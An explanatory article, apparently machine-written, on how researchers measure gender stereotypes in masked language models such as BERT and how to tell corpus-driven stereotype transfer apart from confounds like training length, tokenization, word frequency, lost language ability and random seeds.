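# Do masked language models trained on a domain corpus take on its gender stereotypes, and how is this told apart from other causes?

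## Masked language models and how their gender stereotypes are measured

A masked language model is a neural network trained to fill in blanks in text. A program hides some of the words in a passage, the network predicts them from the words on both sides, and the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, after each error. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, the best-known masked language model. Most research on gender stereotypes in these models is on BERT or close relatives such as RoBERTa and ALBERT.

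Organisations and researchers often train a masked language model on text from a single field, such as hospital notes, court cases, film subtitles or forum posts. A body of text from one field, source or period is called a domain corpus. It has its own vocabulary and facts, and may also have its own habits of writing about men and women. Here, transfer means a change in a model's gender associations caused by the gender associations in the domain corpus. Training on new text also alters a model in many other ways, so a shift in a bias score after training is some evidence of transfer but not enough to establish it. The strength of that evidence depends on what these models learn and what the scores measure.

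### How the models learn

BERT splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single pieces, while rarer words are made up of several. *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) gives the example of "affective", which is not in BERT's vocabulary and so enters the model as "affect" and "##ive", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

During training, a program picks 15% of the pieces at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask symbol. Because that symbol will not appear when people later use the model, the program swaps another 10% for random pieces and leaves the last 10% unchanged. For each picked position, the network computes a number for every piece in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then raises the probability of the original piece. The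 original BERT was trained this way on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia.

The trained network gives a probability for every word or word piece in its vocabulary to fill any blank. For the blank in "____ is a doctor", BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615, according to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021). The training task does not distinguish between grammar, fact and stereotype, because anything that makes the hidden word easier to guess reduces the error. If doctors in the training text are mostly men, "doctor" is a useful clue to "he".

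Three procedures can adapt such a model to a field, and they affect it differently. Continued pretraining takes a finished general-purpose model, the base model, and trains it further on the same fill-in-the-blank task with new unlabelled text. *DPRK-BERT* (2021) used this procedure because its corpus of articles from the North Korean newspaper Rodong News was too small to train a language model from scratch. Training began instead from the weights of KR-BERT, a South Korean model. Any gender associations in the base model are present from the start, and the new text can only modify them.

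Training from scratch begins with random weights, often with a vocabulary built for the new text. *Give your Text Representation Models some Love* (2020) trains a Basque BERT this way, with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces built from the model's own corpus. Such a model inherits nothing from an earlier one, but it also differs from BERT in its vocabulary and usually in the amount of training text, so a comparison between the two is hard to interpret.

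In fine-tuning, the developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples of one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The labels add their own biases. The experiments relevant to stereotype transfer use continued pretraining or training from scratch, in which the model learns only from the text.

Masked language models do narrower work than the chat assistants of 2026, which are built on models that write text from left to right. Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, mention recognizing names in text and sorting texts by topic or intent. Researchers also still study masked models themselves. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), for example, examines how BERT handles explicit cues to a person's gender.

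### What counts as a gender stereotype in a model

Here, a model has a gender stereotype when a word with no gender in its meaning ("nurse", "logical") shifts the model's predictions towards male or female words. Two other things can be mistaken for such a stereotype.

One possible cause is a true difference in rates. Most nurses are women, and a model that had learned only this proportion would still associate "nurse" with "she". This problem is greatest in medicine. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of models trained on clinical text, notes that many conditions affect men and women at different rates, so a statistically significant score does not necessarily mean that the model has an unintended bias. To check for this, the study looked up published disease rates where possible and counted the men and women with each condition in the hospital records.

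Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tested whether the gender lean of occupation words follows stereotypes or actual employment. They used word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, a vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. For some forty occupations, they had the share of women from the US census and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. Each measure predicted the gender lean of the occupation's vector in a model trained on Google News, with the ratings accounting for 66% of the variance and the census shares for 41%. When both went into one regression, the ratings kept their predictive power (p < 0.00001) and the census shares lost theirs (p > 0.2). The vectors therefore followed people's beliefs about jobs more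 closely than the actual share of women in them. Forty occupations and two correlated predictors are weak evidence for a general law, but the design is the right one for separating the two explanations. It requires an outside record of the true rates, which many domain corpora lack.

A model's preference for one gender can also come from how often gendered words appear in its corpus. If a corpus contains three times as many "he"s as "she"s, a model trained on it will tend to favour "he" in nearly any blank, whatever the sentence is about. *UnMASKed* (2024) gave six masked language models 700 prompts about jobs and compared the total probability of male pronouns with that of female ones. BERT favoured male pronouns for science and finance, in line with the stereotype. It also favoured them for art and design and for service management, which the study had marked in advance as stereotypically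 female. The effect sizes for these two fields were 0.80 and 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means that male pronouns always score higher. Raw probabilities cannot show whether BERT's associations for those jobs run against the stereotype or "he" is just a common word.

### The log-probability bias score

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score that corrects for the general popularity of "he". The method starts with a template such as "[person] is a [job]" and has four steps.

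1. Put the job in, hide the person word, and read off the model's probability for "he" in the blank.
2. Hide the job as well, and read off the probability for "he" again. This is the prior: how much the model expects "he" from the shape of the sentence alone.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she", and subtract.

For a context word *a* the result is

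$$\text{score}(a)=\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid a)}{P(\text{he})}-\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid a)}{P(\text{she})}$$

A score of zero means the word changes the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the same factor. A positive score indicates a male association, and a negative score indicates a female one. The numbers below are invented to show what the division does. They describe one model before and after continued pretraining on text in which "he" is very common.

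| Invented example | Job hidden: "he" / "she" | Job is "librarian": "he" / "she" | Ratio for "he" | Ratio for "she" | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.98 |
| After further training | 0.60 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.12 | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.98 |

In the first row, the word "librarian" lowers the probability of "he" by a tenth and more than doubles that of "she", so its association is female and the score has the right sign. A comparison of raw probabilities would class the job as male, because "he" is still likelier than "she", by 0.36 to 0.24. In the second row, the raw lead of "he" grows from 0.12 to 0.42, but the score is unchanged, because the probability of "he" rose everywhere and the effect of "librarian" on it stayed the same. Anyone who looked only at the raw lead would wrongly conclude that the new text had made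 the model far more prejudiced about librarians.

Whether to remove the prior depends partly on what one counts as bias. Delobelle and colleagues describe a 2020 study of a Dutch model that instead treated the general preference for male pronouns as the evidence of bias. The study discounted the link between pronouns and professions because it considered such a link expected in a language with grammatical gender. Separating the two is useful for studying transfer under either definition, since a high frequency of male pronouns in a corpus and a stereotype about librarians are different properties of the text.

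Kurita and colleagues found significant associations in the original BERT in all five categories they tried, including men with careers and women with family. However, the division does not seem to remove the general pull completely. When they scored lists of character traits, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones leaned male. A stereotype about men's character should not make positive and negative traits lean male to the same degree. Filling the second blank with almost any word probably moves BERT towards "he", compared with leaving both blanks empty. If so, a score of zero is not quite neutral, and differences between words, or between two models on the same word, are more trustworthy than a single score.

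The score also has narrower limits. It works best with words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, but many words that carry stereotypes are not, as Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) note in *How Far Can It Go?*. This complicates testing a model with a new vocabulary. The score also cannot distinguish a stereotype from a true difference in rates between genders. Finally, it depends on a few very plain sentences that may be rare in the domain corpus, which is why the study of clinical models rewrote its templates to imitate doctors' shorthand.

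### The SEAT effect size

An older family of tests ignores the model's predictions and looks at its vectors. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put single words into near-empty sentences ("This is Katie.", "Adam is there.") and took the vector that the model computes for the whole sentence. The name of the method, SEAT, stands for Sentence Encoder Association Test. It needs four sets of sentences: male terms *X*, female terms *Y*, and two sets of attributes, *A* and *B*, for instance career words and family words. Closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each term *w* first gets a score of its own,

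$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive if the term lies closer to career than to family. The effect size then compares the male terms with the female ones. Call the average score of the male terms *m₁*, the average score of the female terms *m₂*, and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of all these scores together *σ*. Then

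$$d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sigma}$$

Zero is neutral, and with sets of equal size the value stays between roughly −2 and 2. To test for significance, a program shuffles the terms between *X* and *Y* many times and counts how often a random grouping gives a larger difference than the real one.

SEAT detected little bias in BERT. When it tested how male and female names were associated with career and family, BERT scored 0.08 on sentences, compared with 1.74 for a simple average of older word vectors. May and colleagues warned that a low score does not show that a model is unbiased, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot rule it out. They also had reason to doubt the test itself, because two associations that would be expected to give similar results did not. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for associating men with mathematics over art, but 0.14 for associating men with science over art.

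SEAT's problems may come partly from the vector it uses. For BERT, May and colleagues used the output at a special symbol that starts every input. Devlin and colleagues trained this vector to predict whether one sentence follows another, and they say in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation until it is fine-tuned. Continued pretraining often drops the prediction task. The vector is then no longer trained directly and can change for reasons that have little to do with gender, so a change in SEAT scores after such training is weak evidence about the training text. Later studies often use the vector of the male or female term instead, which works better.

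### StereoSet's three scores

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) replaced empty templates with sentences written by crowd workers in the United States. Each fill-in-the-blank item has a sentence and three ways to complete it. For "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (nonsense). Five other workers checked each item, and it stayed in the set if at least three agreed on the labels. The full set has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion, including 1,026 fill-in-the-blank items on gender. In a second kind of item, the model chooses which of three sentences best follows a first one. For BERT, this relies on next-sentence prediction, a side task that continued pretraining tends to drop.

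BERT's answer is the option with the higher probability in the blank. If an option is split into several word pieces, the probability is averaged over them. Three scores are calculated from these answers.

- The stereotype score (*ss*) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A value of 50 means no preference.
- The language modelling score (*lms*) is the percentage of items on which it prefers a meaningful option to the nonsense one. The ideal is 100.
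- The combined score (*icat*) is

$$icat = lms\times\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

The combined score is 100 for a model that always prefers meaningful options to meaningless ones and chooses stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options equally often. It is 0 for a model that always chooses the stereotyped option or always chooses the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 for a model that picks at random. On the fill-in-the-blank gender items in the public part of the set, the smaller version of BERT had a stereotype score of 61.5 and a language modelling score of 82.5, which gives a combined score of 82.5 × (100 − 61.5) / 50, or about 63.5.

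A fall in the stereotype score is meaningful only if the language modelling score has held up. Nadeem and colleagues found that the two scores rose and fell together across the models they tested, so models that were better at language chose the stereotype more often. A model that guesses at random has a stereotype score of exactly 50. If training on a narrow corpus makes a model worse at ordinary English, its stereotype score will therefore tend to fall towards 50, and the model will seem to have lost its bias. The combined score can't reveal this because it merges the two scores. It also treats stereotype scores of 60 and 40 as equivalent, although the first leans towards the stereotype and the second against it.

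The items also have faults. They record the stereotypes of American crowd workers around 2020, which may differ from those in a corpus of court judgments or old films. Some reward odd behaviour. For example, the set counts "delicious" and "disgusting" as equally proper completions for a chef's food. Delobelle and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Blodgett and colleagues that found many ambiguities and unstated assumptions in StereoSet, as well as data problems in CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark made of paired sentences.

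### Relative distance to male and female terms

The measure that Garg and colleagues used is the simplest of the four. Average the vectors of a list of male words (*he, son, father* and so on) to get one male vector, *v₁*, and do the same with female words to get *v₂*. For a set *M* of neutral words, such as occupations, add up how much farther each word lies from the male vector than from the female one:

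$$\sum_{v_m\in M}\lVert v_m-v_1\rVert_2-\lVert v_m-v_2\rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. A sum of zero is neutral, and a positive sum means the words lie closer to the female terms. Using the cosine instead of the distance barely changed the results.

There is some evidence that this measure reflects something outside the model. In the Google News vectors, an occupation's score rose with the share of women in it and was close to zero for jobs with an even split. However, words that lean in opposite directions cancel in the sum. The positions of single words are also noisy, and Garg and colleagues advise against reading much into them. Finally, the formula requires one vector per word, but a masked language model computes a new vector for a word in each sentence, so anyone who applies the formula to BERT must first choose sentences and average the word's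 vectors across them.

To study transfer, a researcher can train simple word vectors on the domain corpus alone to measure the text's gender lean separately from anything BERT learned in pretraining. That lean can then be compared with how the model changed after training on the same corpus. If the model shifted towards women for words that lean towards men in the corpus, something other than the corpus's stereotypes caused the shift.

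All four measures also respond in some degree to how common a word is, quite apart from its associations.

### Whether the measures agree

Different measures of gender stereotypes often disagree. Kurita and colleagues found five significant associations out of five in BERT with their own score, but none with a SEAT-type vector test on the same model.

Delobelle and colleagues examined whether different templates agree within a single kind of test. They drew twenty random sets of ten professions, scored each set with different templates, and checked whether the templates ranked the sets in the same order, as they should if they measure the same bias. Among nine templates meant to carry no meaning of their own, the correlations were very weak and sometimes negative. The results for "There is the ____" and "The ____ is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation.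 Results were more consistent when the vector came from the target word instead of the whole sentence. They recommend avoiding measures built on vectors, preferring those built on the model's predictions, such as the log-probability bias score, and also testing the model on a real task.

Tokpo and colleagues found that the same change to a model can reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another, which is the most troubling result for studies that compare a model before and after a change. They used a SEAT variant and the log-probability bias score to test the larger BERT and versions of it that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. One alteration retrains the model until the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. This sharply lowered the SEAT score, which indicates less bias, but made the log-probability score worse. Another alteration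 subtracts a "gender direction" from the model's output vectors, and it improved the log-probability score but made the SEAT score worse. Ordinary training on a domain corpus, unlike these alterations, isn't aimed at bias and may not produce such clearly opposite results, but readers can't check this when a study reports only one measure.

A model's bias score can depend on the scoring method, even when the test sentences stay the same. Zalkikar and Chandra scored BERT on CrowS-Pairs in several ways, each giving a percentage where 50 is neutral. The benchmark's own method, which hides words one at a time, gave 60.5, while a later method that leaves every word visible gave 48.3, below neutral. Both scores combine nine kinds of bias, including gender.

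Other studies test whether any of these scores predicts unfair results when people use a model for a task. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found no correlation between bias scores and unfair results across the most widely used language models, and argued from sociology and psychology that none should have been expected. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly interprets the earlier literature as showing that a bias score can change while the model's behaviour in use does not. The scores can still be useful for studying transfer, which concerns associations, but finding transfer does not show that the model causes harm.

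### A measure of what retraining adds

The four measures above each describe one model at a time, so a before-and-after study has to subtract one score from another. Subtracting percentages such as the stereotype score loses information. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype on 60 of 100 items, and continued pretraining shifts it towards the stereotype on 80 of them without changing which option it prefers on any item. The stereotype score would still be 60, so the difference would be zero despite the shift.

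Zalkikar and Chandra propose a score that compares the two models item by item. For each pair of sentences *i*, let Δ(*i*) be the extent to which a model favours the stereotyped sentence over its counterpart. The score is the percentage of pairs on which this preference is stronger in the retrained model than in its base model:

$$100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta_{\text{retrained}}(i)>\Delta_{\text{base}}(i)\big]$$

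The bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, where 80 of the 100 items moved towards the stereotype, the score is 80. The neutral value is again 50. Δ can be defined in several ways. One that worked well hides each word of a sentence in turn, takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's top prediction and the actual word, and averages these differences. A sentence the model predicts well therefore gets a small value. On models retrained with sentences from only one side of the pairs, the score showed the right direction in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the definition.

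The score counts pairs and ignores the size of each shift, so a small shift across most pairs can produce a high value. It therefore needs a significance test or a comparison model beside it. More importantly, the score does not identify the cause of the shifts. A value of 70 after training on hospital notes could result from the notes' stereotypes, their vocabulary or the amount of extra training. Zalkikar and Chandra leave comparing such shifts with the biases in the retraining text to future work.

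## What has to be ruled out before a change is credited to the corpus

Suppose a hospital trains BERT further on its own notes and the model's stereotype score rises from 61 to 66. Whether the notes' gender stereotypes caused the rise depends on what the same model would have scored after the same training on text that matched the notes in everything except gender associations. Such text rarely exists, so researchers use a close approximation, called a control corpus.

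*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of training text as an intervention, like a medical treatment, and the model's later performance as the outcome. Such an intervention seldom changes only one property of the text. A filter meant to remove toxic passages, for example, may also remove a disproportionate amount of dialect. Switching from general English to hospital notes changes vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter along with any gender associations.

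Let *B₀* be the base model's bias score, *B_D* its score after training on the domain corpus, and *B_C* its score after equal training on the control corpus. Then

$$B_D-B_0=(B_D-B_C)+(B_C-B_0)$$

The before-and-after difference in a model's gender bias is the sum of two parts. The first is the difference between the model trained on the domain corpus and a control model, which is the effect of the corpus's gender associations if the control is well matched. The second is the change that any comparable training would have produced. A before-and-after study measures only the sum, which can be large when the first part is zero, or zero when the two parts cancel.

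Training a model from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus's stereotypes. *Is She Even Relevant?* trained a Dutch BERT on 508 books, about 26 million words, so any bias in the model had to come from those books. But a given score could still come from the books' stereotypes, their surplus of male words or the small size of the collection.

### Vocabulary and word splitting

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the pieces in a model's vocabulary. Models trained from scratch often have a new tokenizer, as does SciBERT, a model for scientific papers. A word like "librarian" may then be one piece in one model and three in another. This can affect the log-probability bias score, because hiding a job word leaves one blank per piece, and the number of blanks can itself change the probability of "he".

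Continued pretraining normally keeps the base model's tokenizer, so differences in tokenization can't explain a change. If the tokenizers differ, a researcher can restrict the test to words that are single tokens in both models. This leaves mostly common words and excludes the specialist terms on which a field's habits might be most distinctive. Even with a shared tokenizer, words may get unequal amounts of training, and a model will hardly have trained on a word that occurs only twice in the new corpus.

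### Corpus size and training time

Models pick up stereotypes as they learn a language, so more training can raise a bias score regardless of what is distinctive about the corpus. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked this in models that write from left to right. OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype on 56.9% of the CrowS-Pairs gender items before any training, on 61.6% after 5,000 training steps and on 64.7% at the end of pretraining. Most of the rise in its overall bias score came in the first 7% of the run. A model trained from scratch on a small corpus may still be in this early period of rapid increase, while a finished base model is probably past it.

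A fair comparison needs text samples of equal size and equal numbers of training steps. If only the steps are equal, a model trained on a smaller corpus sees each sentence more often. Collections of text from different decades, for instance, can differ in size as well as in period.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) show how to control for corpus size. They trained small BERT-like models on a corpus of 100 million words, much of it speech to children, children's books and subtitles. In one experiment they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Any fall in bias could have come from the extra text, so they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Its general performance fell as much as the gender-swapped model's, but its bias fell only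 a little.

The removal experiment used the same kind of control. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting an equal number of harmless ones, and both hurt performance equally. The bias score in both experiments combines gender with race, religion and other categories, so the results support the method of control more than any conclusion about gender.

### Era, and the shuffled corpus

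A corpus of court judgments from the 1950s reflects the English of that decade as well as the habits of judges, so a model trained on it could learn associations that were common in all writing of the time. One remedy is to train a control model on general text from the same years. A fuller design trains four models, one each on old legal, recent legal, old general and recent general text. A difference between the legal and general models that appears in both periods points to the field as the cause, while a difference between the old and recent models that appears in both kinds of text points to the era.

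Studies that train one model per decade face a further difficulty, because the method of measurement can itself produce a trend. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, found a case of this in research on how words change meaning, where earlier work had reported a law that frequent words change more slowly. To test the law, they computed a vector for each word in each decade from five-word sequences in English fiction of 1900 to 1999, using 10 million sequences for each year. They measured change as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between a word's vectors in neighbouring decades. The correlation between frequency and change was −0.748, which seemed to confirm the law.

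They then randomly reassigned the sequences to decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century. No word could now change meaning between decades, yet the correlation was −0.747. Almost all of the apparent law was therefore an artefact. A small real effect may remain, because frequency explained 67% of the variance in a regression on the genuine corpus and 56% on the shuffled one.

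The artefact arises because two samples of the same text never give identical vectors. Let *x* and *y* be a word's vectors from two independent samples, each scaled to length 1, and let *μ* be the average such vector. The expected cosine distance between them is

$$E[1-x\cdot y]=1-\lVert\mu\rVert^2=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)$$

The total sampling variance is above zero whenever the vectors vary at all. Rare words have noisier vectors, so they seem to move further.

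The shuffling control was used with static vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, but it works unchanged for BERT because it moves whole passages between periods. If a researcher shuffles documents among decades and trains one model on each shuffled decade, any remaining trend in gender bias cannot come from changing attitudes. Keeping each decade at its original size would also show how much of a trend comes from size alone.

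### How often gendered words occur

A different kind of shuffling breaks up the sentences themselves. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) made five copies of the 2021 English Wikipedia, each with all its words in random order. In this corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. The shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes any real association between words. The researchers then trained two common types of static vectors, word2vec and GloVe, and compared each word's average closeness to female terms with its closeness to male terms.

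Frequent words still leaned male with both types of embedding, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. A bias measure should show no bias in such text, so the lean must come from the method. An alternative measure that counts which words occur near each other showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing "he" until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences of the word were left. The remaining sentences described men in the same way on average, but the measured gender bias of other words changed greatly. When "he" was rare enough in the GloVe training data, "war" and "battle" came out as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could come out as male.

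Domain corpora differ from general text in how often they use male and female words. Notes from a maternity ward, for example, contain far more female words than old naval records do. If a researcher trains static vectors on each corpus to measure its gender stereotypes, the result may partly reflect the ratio of "he" to "she".

Frequency also affects BERT's vectors, but in the opposite direction from the static vectors, where frequent words tended to be more similar to one another. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took some 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word and compared the two vectors BERT gives that word. Even when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, the cosine was lower for words that had been frequent in training, and frequency alone explained 13% of the variation. In the most frequent tenth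 of the pairs, people judged that 54% used the word in the same sense, but a cut-off on the cosine put the figure at only 25%. A simple correction for frequency hardly improved predictions of human similarity ratings in a second dataset.

The work on static vectors is therefore a reason to watch for a similar error in BERT, but it can't be used to predict the error's size or sign. SEAT is vulnerable because it uses cosines between BERT's vectors. Zhou and colleagues did not test gender measures, so we can't tell from their results how far a SEAT effect size would move when a new corpus contains more female words.

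Word shuffling is harder to use as a control for masked models. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on a corpus the size of the original but with words drawn at random according to their frequency. They were studying grammar rather than bias, but their model is the masked equivalent of the shuffled Wikipedia control. Its accuracy on language tasks was on average 18 points lower than the normal model's, so comparing the two models' stereotypes would also pick up their difference in general ability. Shuffling words only within each sentence lowers accuracy by only 3.3 points, but it leaves "nurse" and "she" in the same sentence and so preserves much of the stereotype.

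The prior correction in the log-probability bias score is more practical. If a study reports both the corrected score and the raw probabilities, readers can see how much of a change came from the model's general preference for "he". A model trained on fully shuffled text would be a good test of the correction, because its raw preference for "he" should remain large while its corrected score should be close to zero.

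### Loss of general language ability

The link that Nadeem and colleagues found between language ability and stereotype scores also appears in newer work. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between general performance and bias across sixteen standard language models, and 0.83 across nine of the small BabyLM models. Yahia and colleagues found a similar link within a single model, OLMo 2 1B. Over its first ten saved versions, its gender score on CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of 0.79 with its skill at predicting the last word of a passage.

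Failed training runs suggest that a loss of ability can make a model look fairer than it is. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined copies of a left-to-right model that differed only in their random seed. Two of the 410-million-parameter copies, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden jumps in training error. Yahia and colleagues later scored ten of these copies for bias. Seed 4 had the lowest overall stereotype score on both benchmarks, with 48.8 on CrowS-Pairs against an average of 51.3, and 56.6 on StereoSet against 58.3. Seed 3 was second lowest on CrowS-Pairs but close to the average on StereoSet. Two failed runs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the wider pattern.

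Reporting a measure of language ability, such as StereoSet's language modelling score, beside the bias score guards against crediting the corpus with a drop in bias that comes from a loss of ability. A control corpus that causes the same loss of ability is better, because it shows how much bias disappears with that loss alone. The duplicated sentences in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment served as such a control.

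A model with poor language ability doesn't always score exactly 50. The untrained OLMo model scored 57 on the CrowS-Pairs gender items, presumably because its random preferences happened to favour words or sentence lengths that were more common in the stereotyped sentences.

### Model size

Comparisons often involve published models that differ in both corpus and size. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, studied the effect of size within model families. They gave RoBERTa and T5 the prompt "____ worked as a/an [occupation]" and computed the log-probability bias score, counting it as positive when the model favoured the gender that US employment figures link with the job. The average score rose with size in both families. The share of occupations with a positive score rose with size in T5 but was the same in both sizes of RoBERTa.

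The result was different on Winogender, a practical task in which the model has to work out whom the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time". Each sentence has a twin with the other pronoun and the same correct answer. Larger models made fewer mistakes and were more consistent across twins.

Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of those errors followed the stereotype. Tal and colleagues counted an error as stereotypical if the model failed on the sentence whose pronoun went against the stereotype for the job but not on its twin with the other pronoun. These made up 17% of all errors in the smallest DeBERTa, 29% in the middle one and 41% in the largest. In RoBERTa the share rose from 11% to 21%, and in T5 from 9% to 16%. Errors in the opposite direction became rarer in each family. A larger model may therefore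 have a higher association score and still make fewer gender errors in use.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes the Ettin suite, a set of masked and left-to-right models of several sizes, all trained on the same text. Larger models used female pronouns more, though the trend was irregular among the masked ones. The masked models also used gender-neutral pronouns more often than the left-to-right models did. Size and training task can each change pronoun use without any change in the corpus, so a test of whether models take on a corpus's stereotypes should compare models with the same architecture, size and training task.

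### Chance

Training depends on random choices: the starting weights, the order of the text and, for masked models, which words to hide. A seed fixes these choices. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in seed and found that one measure of occupational gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of the 410-million-parameter model, trained with different seeds. Their gender stereotype scores ranged from 56.9 to 61.3 on CrowS-Pairs (standard deviation 1.3 points) and from 62.8 to 67.5 on StereoSet (1.4 points). Among 25 larger models trained for equally long on different mixtures of text, the standard deviations were 2.8 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.7 on StereoSet. On StereoSet, replacing the whole training corpus moved the gender score little more than changing the seed did. The comparison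 is rough, since the two groups differ in model size and each mixture had only one seed, but it suggests that a difference of two or three points between two single models means little.

Even within one training run, a model's bias score can vary a good deal between checkpoints. OLMo 2 1B scored 63.8 on the CrowS-Pairs gender items after 17,000 steps, 58.4 after 18,000 and 64.1 after 19,000. A researcher who compared only the last two would see a rise of almost six points.

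Results probably vary less with continued pretraining, because every run starts from the same weights, but measuring the variation still requires several seeds. These runs show only how one base model responds. A BERT with different starting weights might respond differently to the same notes.

### Subtracting a control model

The most direct test of transfer is to train the same base model on the domain corpus and, separately, on a control corpus, several times each, and compare the average stereotype scores on gender items. The base model's score cancels out in this comparison. In an invented example, the domain corpus is a set of hospital notes, and the control is general medical text of the same size and period with weaker gender associations. The base model scores 61.0.

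| Invented example | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Rise over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hospital notes | 65.0 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 4.7 |
| Trained on control corpus | 63.5 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 4.0 |

A study with only the second hospital run would report a rise of 6.2 points. With four runs, the estimate is 4.7 points. Training on the control corpus also produces a rise of 4.0 points, which leaves only 0.7 points to credit to the notes' gender associations.

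The runs differ by chance, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points for the notes and 1.2 for the control. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.4^2+1.2^2}{4}}\approx 0.9$$

The remaining 0.7 points is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with no transfer and also with a rise of three points. The experiment accounts for most of the raw change, but it doesn't rule out transfer. If the true difference were 0.7, it would take about 28 runs on each corpus to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

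The result depends on how closely the control text matches the notes in everything except gender stereotypes. If it also differs in style or vocabulary, the 0.7 includes the effect of those differences. If it has the same stereotypes, subtracting its score removes the effect being studied.

### Reversing the genders

Gender-swapped text is a more closely matched control, because the researcher makes it from the domain corpus itself, using a program that exchanges gendered words for their counterparts. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". That study used augmentation, which keeps the original sentence and adds the swapped one to balance the text as a whole. Substitution, which replaces the original sentence with the swapped one, suits a test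 of transfer better, because the original and swapped corpora have the same length and opposite gender associations.

If a model takes on gender stereotypes from its training corpus, a corpus that links surgeons with men should make its association for "surgeon" more male, and the same corpus with the genders swapped should make it more female. A change caused by extra training, new vocabulary or lost ability should be about the same for both versions.

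An exact reversal requires a base model that starts out neutral. Suppose the base model has an association *b* and the corpus an association *c*, both positive for male. Training moves the model a fraction *λ* of the way towards the corpus, and the extra training adds a general drift *n*. The changes are then

$$\Delta_{\text{original}}=\lambda(c-b)+n,\qquad \Delta_{\text{swapped}}=\lambda(-c-b)+n$$

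Half the difference between the scores after training on the original and swapped texts is *λc*, the part due to the corpus's own gender associations. Suppose, for example, that *b* = 0.8, *c* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.5 and there is no drift. The original text lowers the score by 0.2 and the swapped text lowers it by 0.6. Swapping doesn't reverse the direction of the change, because the base model was more stereotyped than the corpus, but half the difference is still 0.2, which reveals the transfer. A researcher who compared the model only before and after training on the original text would find a fall in bias and might conclude that the model had learned no stereotype from it. Real training may not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why the two versions should be compared with each other as well as with the base model.

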